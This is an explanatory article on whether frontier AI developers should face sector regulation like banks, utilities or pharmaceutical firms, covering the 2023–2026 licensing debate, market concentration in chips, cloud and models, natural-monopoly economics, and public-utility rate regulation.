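# Regulating AI companies like banks, utilities and pharmaceutical firms

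## What is sector regulation, and why is it proposed for AI companies?

Sector regulation is a standing set of rules for one industry, which a specialised regulator enforces in addition to the laws that apply to every business. It covers banks, electricity and telephone companies, and drug makers. A bank needs a government permit to operate, an electricity company often needs a commission's approval for its rates, and a drug maker must show an agency that a medicine works before selling it. Since 2023, legislators, scholars and company heads have proposed similar rules for *frontier developers*, the few companies that train *frontier models*, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The debate most often concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind.

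The proposals differ a great deal, partly because the older regimes developed in response to different problems, such as railways overcharging farmers and medicines damaging the liver.

### Acting before harm and after it

General law already applies to AI companies, and three branches of it matter here. Antitrust law forbids cartels and unfair ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly. Liability law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Consumer protection law lets an agency punish deceptive or unfair business practices. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, stressed in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that fraud and discrimination are illegal whatever tool the culprit uses. He quoted Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the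 books."

General law mostly applies after harm has occurred. The main exception is merger review, which lets antitrust agencies stop a merger before it happens. The prospect of paying damages also makes companies careful, but this deterrent is weaker when the harm would exceed everything the company owns, when victims cannot trace the cause, or when a product reaches millions of people while the first lawsuit is still in court. Sector regulation sets requirements before harm occurs. Senator Lindsey Graham illustrated this with a ladder at a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Someone who falls from a faulty ladder can sue the maker, but standards for ladders exist before anyone climbs one.

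Witnesses at that hearing disagreed about how much general law could do. The Decoder reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, said existing agencies and lawsuits "give not enough coverage" and are too slow. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, answered that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that action on present risks should not wait. Senator Christopher Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

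*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can steer a technology while it is young but do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as a reason his company changed its position. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic backed only disclosure requirements. He now thinks the risks have become definite enough for binding rules.

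### Three problems, three older industries

*Market power.* Suppose a farming valley has one railway to the port. The track costs $100 million a year to maintain, however many trains use it, and each tonne of grain costs another $10 to haul. If the valley ships 10 million tonnes a year, one railway can cover its costs by charging $20 a tonne, while two that split the traffic equally would each need $30. This is a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. But with only one railway, the farmers have no alternative if it raises the price to $40. US antitrust law gives them little help, because a firm that acquired its monopoly lawfully may charge what it likes. In *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), Vanderbilt University law professor Ganesh Sitaraman lists other sources of market power, including network effects, where a service becomes more valuable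 as more people use it, and the expense and difficulty of switching to a rival.

*Damage to outsiders.* A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. Once enough depositors expect others to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, and even a sound bank has to sell its loans at a loss. Falling prices then weaken other banks with similar loans, and their depositors run too. Eventually, a shop that never had an account at the first bank cannot renew its credit. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. The bank's owners can lose only what they invested, so they have too little reason to guard against the wider damage. The people harmed would also recover little by suing a bank that has already failed.

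*Buyers often cannot judge quality.* A patient who recovers after taking a pill does not know whether the pill was the cause. Doctors are not much better at judging a drug from their own experience. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a doctor who prescribes the drug to 200 people has about a 2% chance of seeing a case. Without outside evidence, a worthless drug can sell as well as a good one, and the maker of the good one gains nothing by paying to test it.

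Governments have long intervened for these reasons. Carvão and colleagues list addressing externalities, information gaps and systemic risk (failure that spreads through a whole system) among the standard functions of regulation, and trace early US federal intervention to railways, banking and food safety. Congress created the first independent commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887. Policy shifted in the 1970s with the deregulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications. According to Carvão and colleagues, Americans have since treated markets as the default and regulation as a correction. Anyone who proposes a new regime therefore has to name the failure it would correct.

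Some industries fit more than one of the three categories. *Public utility regulation* requires companies to serve all customers on fair terms, often at controlled prices, and most people associate it with electricity and water. Sitaraman counts banks among the industries that historically fell under its principles, along with railways, pipelines, telegraphs and grain elevators. He writes that lawmakers decided which industries belonged by their resemblance to one another, and that besides low prices they wanted reliable service, access for everyone, and fast construction of the network. A call to treat AI "as a utility" could therefore mean a cap on what AI companies charge, or a public effort to build far more of what they sell.

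### The tools, and what they attach to

The table lists seven tools that recur across these industries. The third column gives the main problem each one addresses in its home industry.

| Tool | Meaning | Main problem | Older example | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No operation without a government permit that can be withdrawn | Damage to outsiders | Banks, nuclear plants, radio stations | Company or activity |
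| Approval | No sale until a regulator has accepted test evidence | Buyers who cannot judge quality | Medicines | Product |
| Price control | A regulator sets or caps the price | Market power | Electricity networks | Company |
| Access duties | Service to all comers, or connection for rivals, on fair terms | Market power | Railways, telephone networks | Company |
| Structural separation | A ban on owning or running businesses at two given layers of an industry at once | Market power | The US ban on railways hauling coal from their own mines | Company |
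| Supervision | Continuous official inspection, with power to order corrections | Damage to outsiders | Large banks | Company |
| Disclosure | A duty to publish or report specified facts | Buyers who cannot judge quality | Food labels, share prospectuses | Company or product |

Some regulatory tools now serve purposes beyond their main one. Regulators approve aircraft designs to protect people on the ground as well as passengers, and professional licences help patients who cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one.

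The last column matters more for AI than it may seem. In medicine, separate rules cover the company, the product and its use. European law requires a permit for the company that runs the factory, an approval for each drug, and often a prescription to obtain it.

Montgomery asked Congress in 2023 to regulate AI by use alone. Under this approach, which IBM calls precision regulation, the strictest rules would apply to the riskiest applications, and the technology itself would not be regulated. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as close to the idea. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this could work for a general-purpose tool, since the same model that writes a joke can also produce material for election fraud. Hirono's objection has weight because a rule on use binds the person who misuses a model, and that person may be anonymous, abroad or indifferent to the law.

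Product rules apply earlier, before a model is released, but they are designed for products that don't change afterward. According to Hendrix, Marcus told the senators that weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside software, other programmers had built AutoGPT, a system with access to source code and the internet. A reviewer who had tested the original chatbot would not have tested AutoGPT.

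*Entity-based regulation* applies to a company and its conduct as a whole, so it can cover what happens before any sale, such as how well the company guards a model against theft or how its staff use a model that the public never sees. Most recent proposals combine it with other approaches. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposes that a standards body set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab" and face expectations about cybersecurity and staff vetting. Coverage would therefore depend on the product, but part of the regime would apply to the company.

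### How the comparison reached AI

The current debate over licensing AI companies began at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for large AI efforts, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts. He said he wanted licences for far more powerful future systems and did not think existing models needed them. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold would be by the computing power used for a model, though its capabilities would be a more accurate measure.

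Marcus's model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines. He wanted a safety review before any wide release, in which the developer would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted an agency that could recall a product afterwards. Graham preferred the comparison with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency. The law firm Pillsbury named the Republican Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among them.

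Critics objected quickly. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* predicted that an agency modeled on the FDA or the nuclear regulator would deprive the public of large benefits and add very little safety. Congress passed no licensing law, and by May 2025 Altman was asking in testimony for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier appearance.

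The comparisons returned in 2026, when frontier models proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Amodei cites his own company's Claude Mythos Preview as the decisive example. In June he proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which would let the government block a model's release. In July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, an idea Thomas (2026) had put forward in April. By then Altman favoured an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a stronger CAISI, the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models.

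At an investors' conference in March 2026, Altman predicted that people would buy intelligence on a meter, as "a utility like electricity or water". Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) reported the remark as a pricing plan in which customers would pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes. An electricity company with a local monopoly usually also accepts a duty to serve and regulation of its prices, but Altman offered neither. Scholars such as Sitaraman do use *utility* in its legal sense. The schemes of Amodei and Hassabis address dangerous models, and neither contains a price rule or a ban on owning businesses at two layers of the industry.

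On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that Congress consider independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Placing evaluators inside laboratories is much closer to bank supervision than to drug approval, and the waiting period would bind a company even if it never sold the model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means steering regulation to serve the firms it governs. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen reported that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's previous appeal.

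### A test for the analogies

A regulatory tool from an older industry suits AI only if AI has the problem lawmakers designed the tool to solve, and the conditions that made the tool work also hold for AI. The second requirement is easy to forget, and it includes checking that the tool worked in the older industry.

Radio licensing illustrates the test. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the FCC issues permits, more than three million by Wheeler's count. Two AI models do not interfere with each other in this way, so the original problem is absent. The conditions for enforcement are missing too. FCC vehicles can trace an illegal transmitter by its signal; Wheeler recalls one station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. A copy of an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, sends out no such signal.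 In the Brookings commentary, Wheeler adds that licensing disappointed even in radio, because broadcasters' duties to provide diverse voices and fairness eroded under industry pressure while their protection from competitors remained.

Graham's nuclear comparison fits the problem better, since a reactor and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon both endanger people who never dealt with the company. It only partly fits the conditions for regulation. Reactors are few, expensive and impossible to hide. Training a frontier model is at least expensive enough that few companies attempt it, and Reason noted that Altman presented this in 2023 as a convenience for the regulator. But a finished model is a computer file, so unlike a reactor it can be copied and moved. Once the developer has published it or a thief has taken it, withdrawing the developer's licence does not bring the copies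 back.

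## How concentrated is the AI industry, and is it a natural monopoly?

Whether price controls, access duties and structural separation suit AI depends on how many companies supply each input to an AI service, and on why there are so few. If one large producer can supply an input at a lower cost than several smaller ones, splitting it up would make the input more expensive. If there are few suppliers because of contracts, shareholdings or the difficulty of switching, ordinary competition law could address the problem.

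The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, used compulsory orders to obtain internal documents on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes four layers of the industry: chips that do the calculations, cloud companies that house the chips in data centres and rent them out, developers that use them to train models, and applications through which people use the models. The documents run only to September 2024, and the staff gave no opinion on whether anyone had broken the law.

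### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and its competitor AMD leave manufacturing to firms such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A new chip company therefore doesn't need its own factory, but it does need programmers to write software for its chips. Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers used CUDA, its software for programming its chips, which doesn't work on other companies' chips. A competitor with an equally fast chip would still have to persuade many of them to rewrite their programs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips, but at the time of the FTC study customers could only rent them through those companies' clouds.

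The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) estimated that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the 2024 market for basic cloud infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networks) in the UK and the European Economic Area. Google had 5–10%. The market for ready-made tools for building software in the cloud was less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20–30% and Amazon at 10–20%.

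For years, Microsoft and Amazon had earned substantially more from their clouds than their cost of capital, the return that investors require. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, partly because providers charge fees for moving data out and partly because each provider's tools work differently. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. It recommended that its board consider special conduct rules for both companies, and it later accepted voluntary commitments, as Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes.

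These figures cover all cloud computing. The CMA judged that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers, because AI chips had few customers, mostly model developers. It expected AI to matter more over time.

Entering this market takes a lot of money, which the entrant cannot recover if it fails. In one quarter of 2024, Microsoft had capital spending of $19 billion and Google's parent, Alphabet, had $13 billion, mostly for data centres and servers. The largest cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

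### Model developers and their owners

AI developers' market shares are hard to measure because Google and Microsoft sell their models partly inside search pages and office software. The best figures on a single developer come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

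Training costs less than these sums suggest. In April 2024 Amodei said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he forecast $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026. Investors have been willing to supply far more. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

Much of the industry's money comes from companies in the layers below. Anthropic's two largest cloud suppliers owned 28% of it when its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

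| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending with it | $110 billion, 2026 to 2036 | $121.3 billion, 2026 to 2033 |
| Its own competing models | Nova | Gemini |

If Amazon converted all its Anthropic debt into shares, its stake would reach 23.6%. Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and Microsoft also bought shares in a private sale at the time of the flotation.

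Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. The cloud companies have influence through contracts instead. FTC staff found that developers had to spend a large part of the investment they received on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". At least one developer could not release a model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud. Cloud companies also gained access to model specifications and training methods, and one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" to becoming a significant model developer itself.

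A company that owns part of a competitor has mixed incentives. If a business switches from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude, Google loses a customer. But Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, rents computers to it, and keeps a fee if the business buys Claude through Google's cloud. Google therefore has less reason to cut Gemini's price than a competitor with no ties to Anthropic would.

Anthropic also depends on cloud companies. Sales through their marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and it warns investors that its suppliers may put their own computing needs first. The British authority nevertheless closed its merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

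### Applications

Starting an AI application costs little by comparison, because its maker can rent a model and pay by use. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, built a voice assistant on models from Amazon's catalogue. The large companies' advantage at this layer is their existing customers. Google can put AI answers at the top of its search results, and Microsoft can add an assistant to its office programs.

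A company that controls popular software can also distort competition among the cloud services that run it. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for programs such as Windows Server than it charged some of its own cloud customers. This gave buyers who depended on those programs a reason to choose Microsoft's cloud. A company could use the same method to steer customers towards its own AI models.

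### What makes a monopoly natural

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs, whatever the number of firms in the market today. Let C(q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity q. Costs are *subadditive* at a total quantity Q if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. An industry is a natural monopoly if its costs are subadditive at the quantity that customers buy.

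A hypothetical model costs $5 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of service. One firm that supplies 10 billion units spends $15 billion, or $1.50 a unit. If two firms each train such a model and supply 5 billion units, each spends $10 billion, or $2.00 a unit. Training the second model adds $5 billion at any volume, so one firm is always cheaper, but the difference per unit shrinks as the market grows.

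| Units served | Average cost, one firm | Average cost, two equal firms | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $1.50 | $2.00 | 33% |
| 100 billion | $1.05 | $1.10 | 5% |
| 1,000 billion | $1.005 | $1.01 | 0.5% |

At 100 billion units, customers would do better with two firms at $1.10 than with a monopolist who charged $1.50.

Two competing firms might not both last. If their services are identical, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, and doing so is profitable at any price above $1. This undercutting pushes the price down to $1, where neither firm recovers the cost of training. Eventually one leaves or the two merge, and the remaining firm can raise its price.

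The argument that AI is a natural monopoly depends partly on the assumption that competing products are identical. Films, like AI models, cost a lot to make and little to copy, but people don't expect only one studio to survive, because viewers want different films.

The other assumption is that serving more customers never raises the cost per unit. Suppose a firm that has outgrown its data centres pays $2.50 for each unit beyond 5 billion. Serving all 10 billion then costs one firm $22.5 billion, compared with $20 billion for two. Something similar happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reported that the company blamed an operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. But a shortage makes two firms cheaper than one only if it is limited to the single large firm, because when chips are scarce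 for everybody, two firms pay the higher price too.

### Why models might tend towards monopoly

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), published before ChatGPT's release, Tejas Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies. He thought this especially likely where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong. A service with more users collects more data, which improves its predictions and attracts still more users. He concluded that public oversight would often work better than competition for such services, and that it could address privacy and bias as well as price.

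The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra applied similar reasoning to large language models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They described competition among the leading developers as fierce, but saw economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. Economies of scope arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A general-purpose model has them because a single training run can serve translators, programmers and lawyers. Korinek and Vipra were particularly concerned that the market could tip, meaning that one developer's lead would start to reinforce itself, and that companies could extend their power from one layer of the industry to the next.

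### What the market shows so far

Business customers apparently switch when a competitor's model is better, which suggests that the leader's advantage is not yet reinforcing itself. If it were, the lead would seldom change hands. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". By October, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, after users disliked several of its new models.

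Prices have also come under pressure. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small compared with $17 billion, and total revenue still grew by 47%.

Open-weight models are a more direct check on prices. Their developers have already paid for the training, and any company with suitable computers can run them for customers. Competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which was $1 a unit in the example above. The developer of a closed model can then charge more only if its model is better or more convenient. By August 2026 one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this was twice what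 OpenAI's service for outside software had handled at the end of March.

How much extra a developer can charge for a closed model depends partly on how far ahead the model is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open-weight model's benchmark score. By his measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model a month earlier. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

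Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than it had measured in October 2025. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that one such model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a standard index, at 30% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the scores and list prices came from a benchmarking firm and the vendors.

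This competition has weak spots. Barry found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in computer security, where buyers may badly want the newest model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). American buyers who refuse Chinese models also have a poorer alternative, since Raschka found that the best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies can stop giving their models away, and Mozilla noted that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 before deciding against it. Open weights also don't reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing, because someone still has to rent the machines that run the models.

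Market growth further weakens the natural monopoly argument. Even a $10 billion training run, the top of Amodei's forecast, would equal only about a seventh of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer's fixed costs are higher than this, because it must also pay for experiments and train again when competitors catch up. But most of the $895.4 billion in commitments is probably for costs that rise with the number of customers, because a developer with half as many needs far fewer chips to serve them. The industry seems to be moving down the table in the worked example, towards volumes at which a second or third developer adds little to the average cost.

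The main reason for doubt is that AI models increasingly help to build their successors. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to complete this loop, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A developer whose models speed up its own research could widen a three-month lead to six months, and then to a year. The slight widening that Epoch AI measured is consistent with this effect, but too small to count as evidence that the effect has begun.

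### Power that does not depend on monopoly

A company has power over price when it can charge more than a competitive market would allow, and it loses that power when customers can leave. AI developers also have other kinds of power that competition would not remove. If there were five equally good developers and none made a profit, each would still decide which requests its model refuses, how the model describes a disputed election to millions of people, and whether to train a more dangerous model. Customers who disliked these decisions could switch, but switching would not protect a bystander whom the model harms.

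Control over the technology can therefore be concentrated within a company with a modest market share. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share that carries no right to profits, so that figure measures only their control over the company's decisions.

Cloud companies also gain power from what they learn about their AI partners, even if they never overcharge anyone. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and FTC staff warned that cloud companies could use what they learn from a partner to build competing products.

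Political power is harder to measure. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI came to match all human abilities, concentration in this market could give the AI's owners unprecedented influence over society. Their concern would remain even if three companies shared the market and kept prices low.

More competition can make some of these problems worse. Competition holds down prices, but Anthropic also cites it to investors as the reason for automating its own research. A price cap would not remove the pressure to automate, and a rule that created more competitors might increase it.

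### Which layers come closest

Chip manufacturing looks more like a natural monopoly than chip design does. A leading factory is so expensive that Nvidia and AMD, which compete hard with each other, both have TSMC make their chips. Nvidia's strength owes much to its CUDA software, which makes it harder for customers to switch. Three of the largest buyers of AI chips have responded by designing their own.

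The best evidence of lasting pricing power is in cloud computing. The CMA found that larger providers have lower average costs, but two companies have earned high returns side by side for years, without the ruinous price war that the simple model predicts. Fees and technical obstacles that keep customers from leaving explain much of this, and regulators can reduce them without accepting a single supplier. There is no sign of natural monopoly in applications, where the risk is that owners of established software will favour their own AI.

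AI models meet the formal definition of a natural monopoly on the simplest assumptions, since a second training run always costs extra. In practice, a few developers compete closely, and the premium they can charge is roughly what customers will pay to be a few months ahead. The case for treating a developer as a natural monopoly would be much stronger if companies stopped publishing capable open-weight models, or if one developer's lead began to grow with each generation.

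## What would it mean to regulate AI as a public utility?

American law allows public utility regulation of industries that aren't natural monopolies, so legislators could impose it on AI companies even though several developers compete. The harder question is whether giving AI companies a utility's duties would do any good. The law is this permissive because of two Supreme Court cases.

### From grain warehouses to milk

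In the early 1870s, grain from the western states passed through fourteen warehouses in Chicago on its way east. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on their charges each year. Illinois capped the charges in 1871 and required a licence. Ira Munn and George Scott, who ran one of the warehouses, ignored both rules, and a court fined them $100. They argued that the state had taken their property without due process of law.

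The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed an old English idea that property becomes "affected with a public interest" when its owner puts it to a use the whole community depends on, and that the owner must then accept public control of that use. The phrase had no clear limit, and judges spent the next half-century trying to define one. In the late 1920s the Court struck down state price rules for theatre tickets, employment agencies and petrol because it considered these ordinary businesses.

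In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court stopped trying to define which kinds of business states could subject to price control. Milk prices had collapsed in the Depression, and a New York board had set the shop price at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for eighteen cents, the set price of the milk alone. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts accepted that the milk trade was neither a monopoly nor a public utility in the usual sense, but wrote that there was "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest". A state could control prices in any industry if the rule was a reasonable means to a legitimate end.

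The board's nine-cent price was a minimum, which protected dairy farmers at the expense of people who bought milk. *Nebbia* therefore leaves legislators free to regulate AI prices, even for the benefit of the companies selling AI. The main constitutional limit on price control comes from later cases such as *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), which require that a company still be able to earn enough to attract investors.

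### What a utility gives and what it gets

A traditional electricity company has a *duty to serve*, which means it must supply anyone in its territory who asks and pays, and must build enough capacity to do so. It also has a duty of *non-discrimination*, which means it must offer the same terms to customers in the same position. It may charge a factory less than a house if the factory costs less to supply, but it may not favour a factory because its directors own it.

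*Universal service* goes further and makes a service affordable where it is expensive to provide. Suppose a company supplies 90 homes in a town at a cost of $30 each and 10 farms at $130 each. Charging every customer $40 covers the total cost. Aspen Digital's *Expanding Access to Public AI Models* (2025) reports that almost all US utilities followed this pattern, using revenue from customers to pay for rural lines, roads and pipes. It suggests an equivalent for AI, which works best in English and underserves many languages and cultures.

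The uniform price attracts competitors. A newcomer could offer the town a price of $35 and ignore the farms, and the first company would then have to charge each farm $130. Legislators prevented this with an *entry certificate*, formally a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which a newcomer could obtain only by showing that the public needed its service. The certificate preserved the cross-subsidy but left customers with no other provider, so a commission had to control the price.

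This makes it risky to adopt only one part of utility regulation. Regulators who require a company to serve unprofitable customers also need to ensure it can fund that service, and they need some check on its prices if they protect it from competitors.

### How a commission sets the price

Under *rate-of-return regulation*, the commission first works out how much the company may collect in a year:

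Allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × asset base)

Operating cost covers wages, fuel and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. The asset base is the investment in equipment that customers have not yet repaid, and the allowed return compensates the lenders and shareholders who supplied it.

Suppose a computing provider buys $100 million of chips with a five-year life and spends $20 million a year on electricity and staff. The commission allows a 10 per cent return on its assets. In the first year, depreciation is $20 million and the return is $10 million, so allowed revenue is $50 million. If the provider expects to sell 25 million hours of chip time, it may charge $2 an hour. In the second year, the asset base is down to $80 million, and unless the provider buys more chips, its allowed revenue falls to $48 million.

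Commissions can refuse to count imprudent spending. But the company knows its own business better than they do, and the formula gives it a reason to spend more on equipment.

### The incentive to build too much

Suppose investors in this provider would accept an 8 per cent return. An engineer proposes $20 million of extra equipment, also with a five-year life, that would save $4 million a year in operating costs. Depreciation would also be $4 million a year, leaving nothing to pay investors, so an unregulated firm would reject the proposal.

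| First year, $ million | Original plan | With extra equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Asset base | 100 | 120 |
| Operating cost | 20 | 16 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 24 |
| Allowed return at 10% | 10 | 12 |
| Allowed revenue | 50 | 52 |
| Return that investors require at 8% | 8 | 9.6 |
| Profit above that | 2 | 2.4 |

The regulated firm says yes. Customers pay $2 million more, of which shareholders gain $0.4 million and the rest is waste.

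Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out the general case in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). Let *r* be the cost of capital, *s* the allowed return and *w* the wage. A firm that wants to minimise its costs adds capital until the ratio of capital's marginal product to labour's equals *r/w*. Averch and Johnson showed that when *s* exceeds *r*, a regulated monopolist aims for a lower ratio:

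[r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] / w

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how tightly regulation restricts profit. The firm behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, so it uses too much of it. If the commission sets *s* below *r*, the firm instead puts off building whatever it can.

Early tests of the theory gave conflicting results. Léon Courville and Robert Spann, in separate 1974 studies of American power companies, found that the companies used too much capital, as did H. Craig Petersen in 1975. William Boyes found no such effect in 1976. Paul Joskow pointed out in 1974 that the model misdescribed real commissions, which set prices at a hearing and may leave them unchanged for years, letting the company keep whatever it saves in the meantime.

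Later researchers could make a better comparison, between states that had stopped regulating power stations in this way and states that had not. Meredith Fowlie (2010) found that plants still under regulation were more likely to choose capital-intensive pollution controls, and Steve Cicala (2015) found the same for sulphur controls. The bias seems real in these settings, though neither study shows that it dominates a utility's spending.

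*Price caps* deliberately use the delay that Joskow described. Stephen Littlechild, an economist advising the British government, proposed in 1983 that British Telecom's prices should rise each year by no more than inflation minus a fixed number, X. If inflation is 3 per cent and X is 5, prices must fall by at least 2 per cent, whatever happens to costs. Under a cap, the engineer's proposal would be rejected because the company couldn't raise its price to pay for the equipment.

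A company under a price cap can also save money by letting its service get worse. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010) found longer power cuts among US electricity distributors under such incentive schemes, except where regulators had added quality standards. The regulator must also reset the cap every few years, and because it usually looks at the company's costs and assets first, some of the old incentive to build returns.

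### What competition changed in electricity

In the 1990s, about half the US states decided that generating electricity was not a natural monopoly, although carrying it over wires still was. Companies that owned power stations would compete to sell electricity, and the owners of the wires would remain regulated and carry electricity from all of them.

Power stations became cheaper to run. Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram (2007) found that labour and other non-fuel costs fell by 3 to 5 per cent at privately owned plants in restructuring states, compared with similar plants elsewhere. Cicala found that deregulated plants paid 12 per cent less for coal. In a 2022 study he estimated that using markets to decide which plants should run cut production costs by another 5 per cent.

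Customers did not necessarily receive these savings. Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell (2015) concluded that retail prices since restructuring had depended more on natural gas prices than on the reform. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal found that generators' costs fell in deregulated states but their profit margins rose by more, so prices went up. The worst case was California, where spending on wholesale electricity rose from about $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9 billion a year later. Borenstein, Bushnell and Frank Wolak (2002) attributed 59 per cent of the increase to market power.

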